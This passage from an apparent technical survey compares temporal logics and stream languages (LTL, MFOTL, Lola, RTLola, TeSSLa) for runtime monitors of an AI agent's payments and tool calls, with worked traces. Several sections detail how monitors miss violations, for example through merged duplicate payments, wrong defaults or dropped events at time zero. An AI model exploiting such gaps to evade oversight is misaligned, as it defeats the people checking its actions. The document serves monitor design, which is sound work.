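Boolean streams can express some rules about every n-th event that LTL cannot. In Wolper's classic example, a signal must be true at every odd position and may have any value at the even ones. A rule that a person must review every tenth tool call, and may review others, has the same structure, and four Boolean streams are enough to count to ten. None of the five example rules is of this kind. Where LTL cannot express them, the reason is that they involve unlimited counts, clock times or arguments, which Boolean Lola also lacks.

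### Unlimited counts and clock times

The approval rule needs an unlimited count even for a single payee and amount. Suppose a monitor for it had only ten states. After 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 approvals, it would be in one of its ten states each time, so at least two of these eleven counts would lead to the same state. Say these are 3 and 7. If the agent then made seven payments, the monitor would give the same verdict in both cases, although the user approved all seven payments in one case and only three in the other. The argument works for any fixed number of states. An integer stream solves the problem:

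```
left := left[-1, 0] + (if approve then 1 else 0) - (if pay then 1 else 0)
trigger left < 0
```

If `approve` and `pay` refer only to payee A and the amount 40, `left` is 1 at minute 1, 0 at minute 2 and −1 at minute 30.

In principle, LTL can express a budget with whole-number amounts and a fixed limit of 100, but only with a very long formula. An automaton for this budget needs one state for each total from 0 to 100 and one for "exceeded". The total never falls, so the automaton never returns to a state it has left. The language is therefore star-free, and LTL can express every star-free language.

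The rate rule adds clock times. First-order logic with time distances can state it directly: no three payments x, y and z, in that order, have less than 60 minutes between x and z. An MTL operator limits the time between two points in the trace, but the rule concerns three payments in one window. If all time stamps are whole minutes, a formula can list every possible gap between the payments. For finer time stamps, researchers have studied extra operators that count events in a time interval. Ho and colleagues report that, on sequences of time-stamped events, MTL with these operators is still strictly less expressive than the first-order logic. They make it equally expressive by using generalised versions of "until" and "since" and allowing fractional time limits.

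### What TeSSLa can express

Convent and colleagues describe the power of TeSSLa exactly. Without `delay`, TeSSLa can express a function from input streams to output streams if and only if the function meets four conditions:

| Condition | Meaning | Example of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic | More input can only extend the output | Withdrawing an alarm later |
| Continuous | The output for an endless input contains nothing beyond the outputs for its finite parts | A verdict that depends on whether the agent pays infinitely often |
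| Future-independent | The output up to any moment depends only on the input up to that moment | Marking the payment at minute 2 as "receipt will follow" |
| Timestamp-conservative | Output events occur only at times when an input event occurs | An alarm at minute 80 for the missing receipt |

Adding `delay` removes the last condition but not the other three. A specification without `delay` can still check such output, though not produce it. If another program supplies a list of time-stamped alarms, the specification can determine whether the alarm at minute 80 is correct.

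The theorem sounds like strong evidence for stream equations, but the proof shows where the power comes from. It writes every permitted function in the same form:

```
t   := time(merge(x1, ..., xk))
m   := lift(step)(last(m, t), x1, ..., xk, t)
out := lift(read)(m)
```

At each event, `step` calculates the new memory from the old memory `m`, the current inputs and the time. `read` then extracts the output. Because the memory can hold the whole history and `step` can be any function, a single function can perform the entire calculation. The theorem therefore shows that TeSSLa's operators for combining streams lose no information, but it doesn't show that the equations themselves can calculate much. The same construction works in Lola with a stream that stores the list of all past events.

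TeSSLa loses most of this power when it is limited to simpler functions and data types. If all data are Boolean and time stamps are used only to order events, TeSSLa is equivalent to finite-state transducers, automata that write one output symbol for each input symbol. If a specification can also compare the time between two events with a constant, TeSSLa is equivalent to transducers with clocks.

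Bounded numbers add no expressive power in principle, because Booleans can encode any finite data type, as Scheffel (2021) points out in *Expressiveness and Complexity of Stream-based Specification Languages*. For example, a `UInt32` total in RTLola is equivalent to 32 Boolean streams, or to an automaton with about 4.29 billion states. The number type still makes the specification short enough to write. Scheffel also notes that stream languages with unbounded data are often Turing complete, so they can compute anything that a program can.

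LTL gains some of the same power if its basic statements can refer to calculated values. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that checks an agent's tool calls this way. Ordinary code counts calls and tokens and reads numeric arguments, and the formula uses only the results of comparisons, such as whether a refund is at most $42. In one example, the monitor blocks a $50 refund even though an approval came first. The logic remains LTL on finite traces, and the counters stay outside its automaton. A ContrAgent rule can use only the kinds of quantity that the system already tracks, whereas a Lola specification can define new ones with an equation.

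### Logics with data, recursion and arithmetic

Like LTL, streams of Booleans and numbers cannot remember an unlimited number of payees, because a specification has a fixed number of streams. It needs sets or parameterized streams to do so. MFOTL's quantified variables cover any payee, including one that nobody knew about when writing the rule. But MFOTL has no latch, so if the agent makes one identical payment every minute, the truth value of an MFOTL formula eventually stops changing, as it does in LTL. Boolean Lola and MFOTL can therefore each express rules that the other cannot.

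Recursion gives formulas the self-reference of equations. Standard MFOTL has no recursive definitions, as *SoK* explains, but an extension called "recursive let" adds them, provided that every recursive reference points strictly to the past. Lola's negative offsets serve the same purpose. The latch then becomes a formula, here for an odd number of payments:

```
let odd = (pay and not previously odd) or (not pay and previously odd)
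```

Recursion with data can also follow a chain of unknown length. Suppose a document becomes suspect if it arrives from outside, or if the agent copies text into it from a document that is already suspect:

```
let suspect(y) = external(y) or
                 (exists x: copy(x, y) and previously once suspect(x))
```

A formula without recursion can follow such a chain only up to a length written into the formula. In Lola, a set-valued stream can collect the suspect documents. *SoK* lists as open questions whether realistic attack patterns need recursive rules and whether monitors can evaluate them with acceptable overhead. *Efficient Runtime Monitoring with Metric Temporal Logic* (2013), a case study on Android, had already defined a logic with recursive predicates. It restricts the recursion so that unfolding the definitions provably terminates.

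Aggregation, as in the version of MFOTL by Basin and colleagues, adds arithmetic to formulas, but the definition of a sum cannot use the sum's earlier results. An allowance that refills up to a maximum is most naturally defined with this kind of feedback, because the new balance is the old balance plus the refill, capped at the maximum, minus the latest spending.

Another family of logics adds arithmetic to LTL on finite traces. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (Felli, Montali and colleagues, 2022) lets a formula compare the current value of a variable x with its next value, written x′. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) uses the same notation in the formula `(x' ≥ x) until (x = 10)`, which means that x does not fall before it reaches 10. These comparisons resemble Lola's offsets and also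 need a rule for the end of the trace. Both papers count a comparison as true when the next value is missing.

A similar logic that looks back instead of forward appears in work by Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2026), in *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)*. In their example, an agent receives offers for concert tickets and must keep the cheapest one bookmarked. At each step, the trace contains the current offer t and the bookmarked ticket b. The formula requires b to change to t if t is for the right concert and costs less than the previous b, and to stay the same if t costs more or is for another concert. A Lola specification could perform the same check, but it could also compute the cheapest ticket itself:

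```
best := if right_concert(t) and price(t) < price(best[-1, none])
        then t else best[-1, none]
```

Here `none` is a placeholder with an infinite price. The formula works only if the trace includes the agent's bookmark, while the equation needs only the offers.

The main difference between equations and formulas is that an equation introduces a new named value, while a formula in these logics relates values that the trace already contains. This also explains the latch. If the trace contained a variable `even`, plain LTL could check that it changes at every payment and at no other time, but LTL has no way to introduce the variable.

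Felli and colleagues also need an extra variable to compare x with its value two steps ahead. They add a variable u, which holds the next value of x, to the trace and then compare x with the next value of u.

### The future

Temporal logics often look forward, and Lola's positive offsets can imitate this. Torfah translates LTL's "next" and "until" into RTLola as follows, with a and b as Boolean streams:

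```
output next: Bool := a.offset(by: 1).defaults(to: true)
output until: Bool := b | (a & until.offset(by: 1).defaults(to: false))
```

The default determines whether `next a` is true at the last event. It is true in this version and false in the translation by Bozzelli and Sánchez.

Boolean Lola specifications recognise the same regular languages with or without forward references, but forward references change which event receives a verdict. A forward-looking receipt rule marks the payment at minute 70 as the one without a receipt, whereas a backward-looking rule can only raise an alarm later, once the receipt is missing.

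Time limits make the translation harder. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies timed operators to numeric signals, as in "a until b, between 2 and 10 minutes from now", where a and b can be comparisons such as "the balance is above 50". When one timed operator contains another, the inner time limit starts at a different moment each time the inner operator is evaluated, so one stream per operator isn't enough. Torfah therefore turns each part of the formula into a stream parameterized by the starting time.

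If a rule requires a receipt within 10 minutes of a payment, the payment at minute 70 would create an instance with starting time 70. RTLola would evaluate this instance whenever a signal changed and once more at minute 80, in case nothing had changed by then. If no receipt had arrived, the result at minute 80 would be false and the instance would close. The encoding works only for signals that stay constant between events. It also requires evaluating a stream at a calculated time, which Torfah notes StreamLAB did not yet support.

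Scheffel defines an extension of TeSSLa with forward references. Even with such operators, stream languages cannot express one kind of property that LTL can express on infinite traces. For example, the formula `always eventually report` means that the agent never stops sending reports, however long it runs. Scheffel notes this limit of stream languages but sees no practical loss, because nobody can completely check such properties on a running system.

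In *Monitorability of Expressive Verdicts*, Gorostiaga and Sánchez formalize which verdicts a finite trace can rule out. No finite trace can rule out either true or false for `always eventually report`. Numeric results can be easier to narrow down. In the example trace, the agent's spending reaches 110 at minute 55, so the monitor can then rule out every lifetime total below 110. It cannot rule out any higher total while the agent can still pay.

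### Which languages can express the five rules

The table shows whether a specification exists, not how long it is. "Fixed limit" means the author must know the limit in advance and list the possible totals. "Fixed list" means the author must know the payees in advance and list them. "Ticks" are regular clock events in the trace.

| Language | Budget | Rate | Payee | Approval | Receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
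| Past-time LTL | Fixed limit | No | Fixed list | No | No |
| Boolean Lola | Fixed limit | No | Fixed list | No | No |
| MTL | Fixed limit | Yes, by listing cases for whole minutes | Fixed list | No | Yes, with ticks |
| LTL with arithmetic | If the trace records the total | If the trace records the count | If the trace records the match | If the trace records the balance | If the trace records the waiting time, with ticks |
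| MFOTL | Fixed limit | Yes, by listing cases for whole minutes | Yes | No | Yes, with ticks |
| MFOTL with sums and counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with ticks |
| Lola with numbers and sets | Yes | Yes, with time stamps as input | Yes | Yes | Yes, with ticks and time stamps |
| RTLola | Yes | Yes, with a sliding window | Yes, with parameterized streams | Yes, with parameterized streams | Yes, with a clock-driven stream |
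| TeSSLa | Yes | Yes | Yes, with sets | Yes, with a table of counts | Yes, with `delay` |

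## Are budgets, counters and rate limits easier to write as stream equations?

Budgets, counters and rate limits are much easier to write as stream equations than in LTL, MTL or plain MFOTL. Most of this difference disappears when MFOTL is extended with sums and counts. The budget formula in the extended logic is about as long as the equations, and most changes to the rule take a small edit in either style. The two styles differ more in which mistakes are easy to make and in how much the monitor has to store.

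### The budget as a running total

RTLola's budget specification has close counterparts in Lola and TeSSLa:

```
Lola:    total := total[-1, 0] + (if pay then amount else 0)
         trigger total > 100

RTLola:  input amount: UInt32
         output total: UInt32 := total.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: 0) + amount
         trigger total > 100

TeSSLa:  total := merge(last(total, pay) + pay, 0)
         over  := total > 100
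```

On the example trace, all three find the violation at minute 55. A dash means that the stream has no value at that minute.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 30 | 33 | 54 | 55 | 58 | 69 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lola | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 120 |
| RTLola | – | – | 40 | – | 80 | – | – | 110 | – | – | 120 |
| TeSSLa | 0 | – | 40 | – | 80 | – | – | 110 | – | – | 120 |

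Lola evaluates its trigger at every event, so the trigger fires four times, including at the receipt at minute 58 and the approval at minute 69. RTLola and TeSSLa raise an alarm only at the two payments. A Lola specification can raise a single alarm with `trigger total > 100 and total[-1, 0] <= 100`.

A limit of 1,000 instead of 100, or amounts in cents instead of whole units, changes one number in each specification.

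### The same budget in LTL

The automaton has one state per total and one for "exceeded", so a limit of 100 takes 102 states in whole units and 10,002 in cents. No two of these states can be merged. For example, the agent may still pay 20 after a total of 80, but not after 81.

One way to write the formula defines a statement for each total that the agent may have reached:

```
atleast_1 = once pay≥1
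atleast_2 = once (pay≥2 or (pay=1 and previously atleast_1))
atleast_3 = once (pay≥3 or (pay=2 and previously atleast_1)
                        or (pay=1 and previously atleast_2))
...
always not atleast_101
```

Here `pay=2` is a true-or-false statement, "a payment of exactly 2 occurs", because LTL cannot treat the amount as a number. The definition of `atleast_k` has k cases, so the 101 definitions have 5,151 cases in total. If amounts are in cents, there are 10,001 definitions with about 50 million cases.

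Even this relies on named definitions, which plain LTL lacks. Copying each definition into the next roughly doubles the number of payment statements at every step, and the final formula contains 2^101 − 1 of them, about 2.5 × 10^30.

The monitor remains small. Seven bits are enough to number 102 states, and 14 are enough for 10,002. The only difficulty is writing the formula, and a program could generate the 5,151 cases. If every amount is a multiple of ten, as in the example trace, 12 states are enough.

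### The budget as a sum in MFOTL

With aggregation, the budget fits into one formula again:

```
always, for all s:
  s = SUM of a over all (p, a, i) with once (pay(p, a) and tp(i))
  → s <= 100
```

The sum covers every combination of payee p, amount a and event number i for which such a payment has occurred. MonPoly's built-in predicate `tp(i)` gives the event's position in the trace. At minute 55, the combinations are (A, 40, 2), (A, 40, 4) and (B, 30, 7), so the sum is 110.

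The event number looks redundant, since the rule doesn't mention it, but without it the formula gives the wrong answer. MFOTL collects the combinations in a set, and a set contains each member only once. The two payments of 40 to A then become one:

| Minute | Without event numbers | Sum | With event numbers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (A, 40) | 40 | (A, 40, 2) | 40 |
| 30 | (A, 40) | 40 | adds (A, 40, 4) | 80 |
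| 55 | adds (B, 30) | 70 | adds (B, 30, 7) | 110 |
| 70 | adds (C, 10) | 80 | adds (C, 10, 10) | 120 |

The total at minute 55 is 70, and the monitor misses the violation. The total stays too low, ending at 80 when the agent has spent 120.

In an example by Basin and colleagues, Bob withdraws 9 and 3 at time 5 and another 3 at time 8. Under the published definition, their formula without identifiers gives 12 at both times, because the two withdrawals of 3 count as one. When they attach the time stamp to each withdrawal, the formula gives 15 at time 8. Two equal withdrawals with the same time stamp would still count as one, so they suggest adding the position in the trace.

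MonPoly lets a log group simultaneous events at one position, and two identical payments in the same group are still a single member of a set. An agent that sends two identical payments in parallel therefore needs a separate identifier for each call. Duplicates also merge if the brackets are misplaced, as in `(once pay(p, a)) and tp(i)`, where i is the current position instead of the payment's.

*Specification-Driven Predictive Business Process Monitoring* (2019) describes the same loss of values and avoids it with a language that collects values in a bag, where duplicates count separately. SQL also keeps duplicates unless the query uses DISTINCT. Basin and colleagues did not use bags for the whole logic because a payment that satisfies both halves of "a or b" could count once or twice, and some choices break standard laws of logic. They consider the problem even harder for "not".

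A running total adds each payment as it arrives, so equal payments at different times cause no trouble. Simultaneous payments can cause trouble because Convent and colleagues define a TeSSLa stream as having at most one event per timestamp. If the clock records only whole minutes and the agent pays twice in the same minute, one stream cannot hold both payments.

### The rate limit

Torfah gives an RTLola specification that detects bursts of network packets by counting those of the last ten seconds whenever a new one arrives. The rate rule has the same form:

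```
input amount: UInt32
output recent := amount.aggregate(over: 60min, using: count)
trigger recent > 2
```

The counts at the four payments are 1, 2, 3 and 3, so the trigger fires at minutes 55 and 70. StreamLAB doesn't accept this form, since Faymonville and colleagues restrict windows to periodic streams. An offset avoids the window altogether:

```
input paid_at: Int64
trigger paid_at - paid_at.offset(by: -2).defaults(to: -60) < 60
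```

The stream `paid_at` contains the minute of each payment. The agent breaks the limit exactly when the payment two places back is less than 60 minutes old. That payment's age is 55 − 2 = 53 minutes at minute 55 and 70 − 30 = 40 minutes at minute 70, so the agent breaks the limit both times. This version gives exact results at every payment and stores two numbers. A limit of ten payments needs an offset of −10 and ten stored numbers.

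In MFOTL with counts, the rule closely resembles the budget:

```
always, for all c:
  c = CNT of all (p, a, i) with once[<60 min] (pay(p, a) and tp(i))
  → c <= 2
```

Leaving out the event number causes a different error here. At minute 55, the formula counts only (A, 40) and (B, 30), so the monitor reports nothing. At minute 70, the window contains three different payments, so the monitor reports the violation 15 minutes late and attributes it to the payment to C.

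Plain MFOTL has no counts, so the formula must name three separate payments. Below, `paid` stands for "some payment occurs":

```
always, for all i, j, k:
  not (i < j and j < k
       and once[<60 min] (paid and tp(i))
       and once[<60 min] (paid and tp(j))
       and once[<60 min] (paid and tp(k)))
```

The formula gets longer as the limit rises, because a limit of n payments needs n + 1 payment conditions. The MTL formula grows far more, because it has to list the possible gaps between payments, with a single upper bound for the last one.

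| Payments allowed per hour | Payment conditions in plain MFOTL | Cases in MTL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 60 |
| 3 | 4 | 1,830 |
| 5 | 6 | 595,665 |
| 10 | 11 | about 49 billion |

The plain MFOTL formula also takes a lot of computation to evaluate. MonPoly finds every combination of values that violates a formula. If an agent makes 20 payments in an hour under a limit of ten, there are 167,960 ways to choose eleven of them. The version that counts payments returns one number, 20.

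Some temporal logics have counting built in. *Trace checking of Metric Temporal Logic with Aggregating Modalities using MapReduce* (2014) describes SOLOIST, an extension of MTL that can limit the average or maximum number of events per hour over the last ten hours. SOLOIST counts events but does not add up amounts, so it suits the rate rule but not the budget. To find the maximum, it divides the period into separate hours, counting back from the current moment. At minute 100 of the example trace, the last two hours contain two payments each, so the limit seems to hold. A SOLOIST rule therefore has to hold at every payment, because the most recent hour then ends at that payment.

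No language prevents mistakes at the edge of a time window. In Basin and colleagues' paper on the MonPoly tool, the printed formula's window excludes a withdrawal made exactly 30 days ago, but the version in their input file includes it.

### Four changes to the rules

**Refunds.** Suppose a refund of 20 arrives at minute 40. The total should then be 60, and the later payments should bring it to 90 and 100, within the budget. In Lola, the author subtracts the refund in the equation for `total`. In RTLola, payments and refunds arrive at different times, so each needs its own running total:

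```
input amount: Int64
input refund: Int64
output paid     := paid.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: 0) + amount
output refunded := refunded.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: 0) + refund
output total @(amount || refund) := paid.hold(or: 0) - refunded.hold(or: 0)
trigger total > 100
```

Convent and colleagues use this pattern in TeSSLa for a buffer. They count reads and writes separately and recompute the difference when either count changes.

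In MFOTL, the author can add refunds to the same sum as negative amounts, by replacing `pay(p, a)` with `(pay(p, a) or (exists b: refund(p, b) and a = -b))`. Subtracting one sum from another also works, but it can fail when the sums are grouped, for example by user. Under the definition by Basin and colleagues, an ungrouped sum over no events is 0, but a grouped sum over no events has no value. Their own example about overdrawn accounts has this problem. It compares two grouped sums to forbid withdrawals by users whose withdrawals have exceeded their deposits all week. A user who has never deposited anything has no sum of deposits, so the comparison fails and the formula permits the withdrawal.

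The LTL formula needs a rewrite, because "once the total has reached k" no longer means that it is still at least k.

**A daily reset.** Danielsson and Sánchez (2023), in *Decentralized Stream Runtime Verification for Timed Asynchronous Networks*, give a Lola sum with a reset. With the names changed, and with `amount` equal to 0 at events other than payments, it reads:

```
acc   := amount + total[-1, 0]
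total := if reset then 0 else acc
```

This discards any amount that arrives together with the reset. Suppose midnight falls between minutes 54 and 55, so that the payment of 30 is the first event of the new day and carries the reset. The total is then 0 instead of 30, and 10 instead of 40 after the next payment. A daily budget needs the reset to apply only to the old total:

```
total := (if reset then 0 else total[-1, 0]) + amount
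```

In the MFOTL formula, replacing `once` with `since` makes the sum cover `(not reset) since (pay(p, a) and tp(i))`. This counts the first payment of the day correctly, because `since` applies its condition only to events after the payment. The LTL version requires editing all 101 definitions.

To add a warning at 80 percent of the budget, RTLola needs one more line, `trigger total >= 80 "80 percent spent"`, which first fires at minute 30. In MFOTL, the author can lower the threshold in the existing formula. MonPoly then prints the sum, 80 at minute 30 and 110 at minute 55, so the operator can tell a warning from a violation. The change takes almost no extra work in LTL, since `atleast_80` already exists.

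**A budget that depends on an earlier result.** Suppose the agent calls a tool that returns the current limit. Lola needs one more stream, which keeps the latest value:

```
cap := if new_limit then limit else cap[-1, 100]
trigger total > cap
```

Basin and colleagues express the same idea in MFOTL with the condition `(not exists m: limit(m)) since limit(l)`, which selects the latest limit l, and then compare the sum with l. This is also a local edit. Before the first result arrives, however, the equation uses a default limit that its author has to choose, here 100, while the formula has no l to compare with and so allows any spending. Basin and colleagues avoid this by assuming that every new account starts with a limit event. In LTL, the author needs a case for each possible limit.

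| Change | Stream equations | MFOTL with sums | Past-time LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Local edit; a second total in RTLola and TeSSLa | Local edit | Rewrite |
| Daily reset | Local edit | One operator | Edit to every definition |
| Warning at 80 percent | One more trigger | One number | One more formula |
| Limit from an earlier result | One more stream | One more condition | A case for every possible limit |

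### Mistakes that equations invite

A running total needs a starting value, and what happens if it is omitted depends on the language. Lola's syntax requires a default for every offset. Torfah leaves the default out of the first counter in the tutorial and soon explains why it is necessary. RTLola's type checker catches the omission. In TeSSLa, the shortened equation `total := last(total, pay) + pay` is well-formed, but there is no earlier total at the first payment, so the stream gets no value then or at any later payment. The monitor therefore never raises an alarm.

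A wrong default is harder to find, because every tool accepts it. If the rate rule with the offset used 0, which looks like a natural default for a time, the difference at minute 2 would be 2 − 0 = 2, and the monitor would raise an alarm at the first payment.

Another mistake is to update the total at the wrong events. In the example trace, both approvals and payments have an amount. If the program that feeds the monitor copies every amount into the `amount` stream, the total is 40 at minute 1, 80 at minute 2 and 120 at minute 30, and the trigger fires 25 minutes early. This mistake is less likely in MFOTL, where the formula itself names the event `pay`.

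Refunds create a subtler version in RTLola. An author might try to manage with a single total:

```
output total @(amount || refund) :=
  total.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: 0) + amount.hold(or: 0) - refund.hold(or: 0)
```

RTLola accepts this equation, but `hold` also returns amounts that the total already includes. When the refund of 20 arrives at minute 40, the monitor adds the old payment of 40 again and gets 100 instead of 60. At minute 55, it subtracts the old refund again, gets 110, and raises a false alarm.

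Windows can also count the wrong events. In StreamLAB, `count` returns the number of values in the window, whether they are true or false. If a Boolean stream records whether each event is a payment, its count reaches 3 at minute 2, after one lookup, one approval and one payment. An example in the first RTLola paper, by Faymonville and colleagues, applies `count` to a Boolean stream to find cars with more than five off-road pickups in eight hours. Under StreamLAB's definition, that specification would also count the times when no pickup took place.

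### Where the advantage remains

D’Angelo and colleagues designed Lola to compute statistics as well as check correctness, and numeric rules are much easier to write as stream equations than in LTL, MTL or plain MFOTL. But many temporal logics have since gained arithmetic. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) lists extensions of signal temporal logic that add sliding windows and integrals, for example to limit average power consumption while a certain mode is active. *Formalization of an Optimized Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* proves the correctness of a monitor for a logic that includes MFOTL and supports counts and sums.

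Speed is also a weak argument for equations. In a 2015 paper, Basin and colleagues tested a 31-day withdrawal limit on a simulated log of 2,000 days, with 500 users who each made about five withdrawals a day. MonPoly processed these roughly five million withdrawals in 48 seconds and used less than 50 megabytes of memory. STREAM, a data-stream system with an SQL-like language, took 14 seconds. These times don't cover Lola, RTLola or TeSSLa, but both tools are far faster than a single agent's payments require.

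The two approaches differ in memory use when the budget covers the agent's whole lifetime. The equation stores one number. MonPoly can update a sum without recalculating it, but it also stores the set of payments behind the sum. Each payment has its own entry in that set because its event number keeps it from merging with equal payments, so a thousand payments take a thousand entries. The 31-day limit avoids this growth because old withdrawals leave the window.

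Equations are also clearly simpler for an allowance that refills up to a maximum. Suppose it starts at 100, refills by 1 per minute and never exceeds 100:

```
left := min(100, left.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: 100)
                 + paid_at - paid_at.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: 0)) - amount
trigger left < 0
```

With `amount` and `paid_at` arriving together at each payment, `left` is 60, 48, 43 and 48 on the example trace. These values can't be computed directly from a sum of payments, because the cap discards some of the refill. At minute 2, for example, the allowance is already full, so the cap discards two minutes' worth of refill.

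MFOTL with aggregation can still express this allowance, but only indirectly. For each payment so far, the formula calculates what would be left now if the allowance had been full just before that payment, then takes the smallest result. At minute 70, the four results are 48, 60, 75 and 90, so the formula gives the correct balance of 48. This requires comparing every payment with all later ones, or about half a million pairs after a thousand payments.

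Recursive definitions remove this detour. Zingg, Krstić and colleagues, in *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules*, add them to MFOTL in VeriMon, a monitor with a computer-checked correctness proof. A running total then looks like this:

```
let before(r) = previously total(r)
                or (r = 0 and not previously exists x: total(x))
let total(s)  = (exists p, a, r: pay(p, a) and before(r) and s = r + a)
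                or (before(s) and not exists p, a: pay(p, a))
```

This is the Lola equation in logical notation, with the default of 0 in the second line. The definition also requires each payment to have its own position in the trace. If payments of 40 and 30 occur at the same position, `total` holds for two values, one that adds only the 40 and one that adds only the 30.

Some numeric rules are simpler to write in temporal logic. One policy that Basin and colleagues formalize allows at most five "peaks" in 31 days, where a peak is a withdrawal of at least twice the average for that period. Whether a withdrawal is a peak can change as the average changes. After withdrawals of 10 and 30, the average is 20, so the 30 is not a peak. After three more withdrawals of 10, the average falls to 14, and the 30 becomes a peak. MFOTL can express this rule directly as a count over an average, because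 the monitor compares all stored withdrawals with the new average. A running counter can't do that, since it would have to revise its earlier decisions. A Lola specification would need a stream that stores the list of recent withdrawals and a function that goes through the list at every step.

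## How does each style track an argument from one tool call to another?

The payee rule connects an account in a lookup result to the same account in a later payment. In MFOTL, the rule's author uses the same variable for both, and the monitor finds the values that satisfy the formula. In a stream language, the rule's author has to store the returned payees, either as a set in a single stream or in a separate stream for each payee.

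### How MonPoly evaluates the payee rule

In MFOTL, the payee rule is:

```
always, for all p and a:  pay(p, a) → once returned(p)
```

MonPoly reports the values that break a rule, so it evaluates the opposite condition:

```
pay(p, a) and not once returned(p)
```

According to Basin and colleagues, MonPoly starts with the innermost parts of the formula and computes a table for each part, listing all values that make it true at the current event. The table for `pay(p, a)` contains only the current payment. The table for `once returned(p)` grows as the monitor adds the payees from each new lookup. MonPoly then removes every payment whose payee is in the `once returned(p)` table, and any row that remains is a violation.

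| Minute | `once returned(p)` | `pay(p, a)` | Remaining rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B | – | – |
| 2 | A, B | (A, 40) | – |
| 30 | A, B | (A, 40) | – |
| 55 | A, B | (B, 30) | – |
| 70 | A, B | (C, 10) | (C, 10) |

At minute 70, MonPoly prints the time with the values C and 10, so the operator can see which payment broke the rule.

This method needs finite tables. On its own, `not once returned(p)` is true for every name that no lookup has returned, and there are infinitely many possible names. MonPoly therefore accepts a negated part only beside a positive part that supplies its values, as `pay(p, a)` does here. Suppose each lookup also returns the account holder's name, n. MonPoly would reject `pay(p, a) and not once returned(p, n)`, because n appears only in the negated part. The rule's author has to write `not once (exists n: returned(p, n))`, which means no lookup returned p under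 any name. *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* explains that DejaVu has no such restriction because it stores sets of values as decision diagrams instead of tables.

Adding a time limit to the lookup takes only a few more characters. With `once[<=60 min] returned(p)`, a payment to A at minute 61 would break the rule because the lookup would be more than an hour old. The monitor then has to store a time with each lookup result. Schneider, Basin and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, use a list of time-stamped tables for this. They proved their monitor correct with a proof assistant. On a formula with past and future operators, their monitor processed about 4,000 events per second, compared with 23,000 for MonPoly. They also compared outputs on random inputs and found corner cases in which MonPoly and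 DejaVu deviated from the logic's standard definition.

### A set as the value of a stream

A Lola stream whose values are sets can do the work of MonPoly's lookup table:

```
known := known[-1, {}] ∪ (if lookup then returned else {})
trigger pay and payee not in known
```

The input `returned` contains the set of payees in the current lookup result. On the example trace, `known` is {A, B} from minute 0 onwards, and the trigger fires at minute 70. Making payees expire after an hour takes more work than in MFOTL, because the specification must store a time with each payee and define a function that removes old entries.

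TeSSLa can also use sets, but a direct translation fails on this trace:

```
known := merge(union(last(known, returned), returned), {})
```

Like the TeSSLa counter, this equation misses events at time 0. It loses A and B, so the monitor would raise a false alarm at minute 2. Starting the clock one minute before the first event solves the problem.

Lola's definition allows any data type, but most stream tools support only a few. Ceresa, Gorostiaga and Sánchez (2020), in *Declarative Stream Runtime Verification (hLola)*, note that adding a type usually means changing a tool's parser, internal representation and runtime system. Their tool, HLola, embeds Lola in the programming language Haskell. It builds every expression from constants, function calls, current stream values and offsets. The engine handles the offsets and Haskell does the calculations, so a stream can contain almost any Haskell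 type, including sets and lookup tables.

HLola users can also define functions that take streams as arguments. Its library for past-time LTL defines "once" as such a function. A user can apply it to any Boolean stream, but has to choose the stream before the monitor starts. These functions therefore can't create a stream for a payee that first appears during the run, so the user needs a set or a table instead. A Haskell compiler has to process each specification, and Gorostiaga and Sánchez warn in *HLola* that the compiler's error messages may be "rather cryptic".

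### One stream per payee

Torfah warns that sets and tables can make a specification hard to understand, and that updating them takes extra work both for the author and for the monitor. The alternative is a parameterized stream, a template from which the monitor creates one stream for each value of a parameter. In RTLola, with account numbers as payees, the rule looks like this:

```
input returned: UInt64
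input removed: UInt64
input payee: UInt64
output known(p)
  spawn with returned
  eval when p = returned with true
  close when p = removed
trigger @payee !known(payee).hold(or: false) "Unknown payee"
```

The three indented lines control the life of each instance:

- `spawn` creates an instance for each new account number that arrives on `returned`. If one already exists for that number, nothing happens.
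- `eval` determines when an instance gets a value, and which value. Here, an instance becomes true when a lookup returns its account number.
- `close` deletes an instance and frees its memory, in this case when the user removes the payee.

An RTLola input has only one value at a time, so the lookup at minute 0 has to deliver A and B one after the other. The monitor then has two instances, `known(A)` and `known(B)`. At each payment, the trigger reads the instance for the current payee. The payment at minute 70 is to C, which has no instance, so `hold` returns the default, `false`, and the trigger fires. If the default were `true`, the monitor would accept every unknown payee.

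Parameterized streams are most convenient when each payee needs its own calculation. The following lines limit the total paid to any one payee to 70:

```
input amount: UInt32
output paid_to(p)
  spawn with payee
  eval when p = payee with paid_to(p).last(or: 0) + amount
trigger @payee paid_to(payee).hold(or: 0) > 70
```

The equation is the same as for the overall budget, with `last` as shorthand for an offset of -1. In the example trace, the total for A reaches 80 at minute 30 and the trigger fires. The change is also small in MFOTL with sums, where the author would group the existing sum by payee.

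### Approvals that the agent can use only once

Adding variables to the simple approval formula connects the approval to the payee and amount:

```
always, for all p and a:  pay(p, a) → once approved(p, a)
```

The formula now rejects a payment of 50 after an approval of 40, but it still accepts the second payment to A at minute 30. MonPoly adds (A, 40) to the table for `once approved(p, a)` at minute 1 and never removes it.

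In Lola, the author can remove an approval when the agent uses it:

```
ready := (ready[-1, {}] ∪ (if approve then {(payee, amount)} else {}))
         \ (if pay then {(payee, amount)} else {})
trigger pay and (payee, amount) not in ready[-1, {}]
```

The backslash removes the elements of the second set from the first.

| Minute | Event | `ready` before | `ready` after | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
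| 1 | approve(A, 40) | empty | (A, 40) | no |
| 2 | pay(A, 40) | (A, 40) | empty | no |
| 30 | pay(A, 40) | empty | empty | yes |
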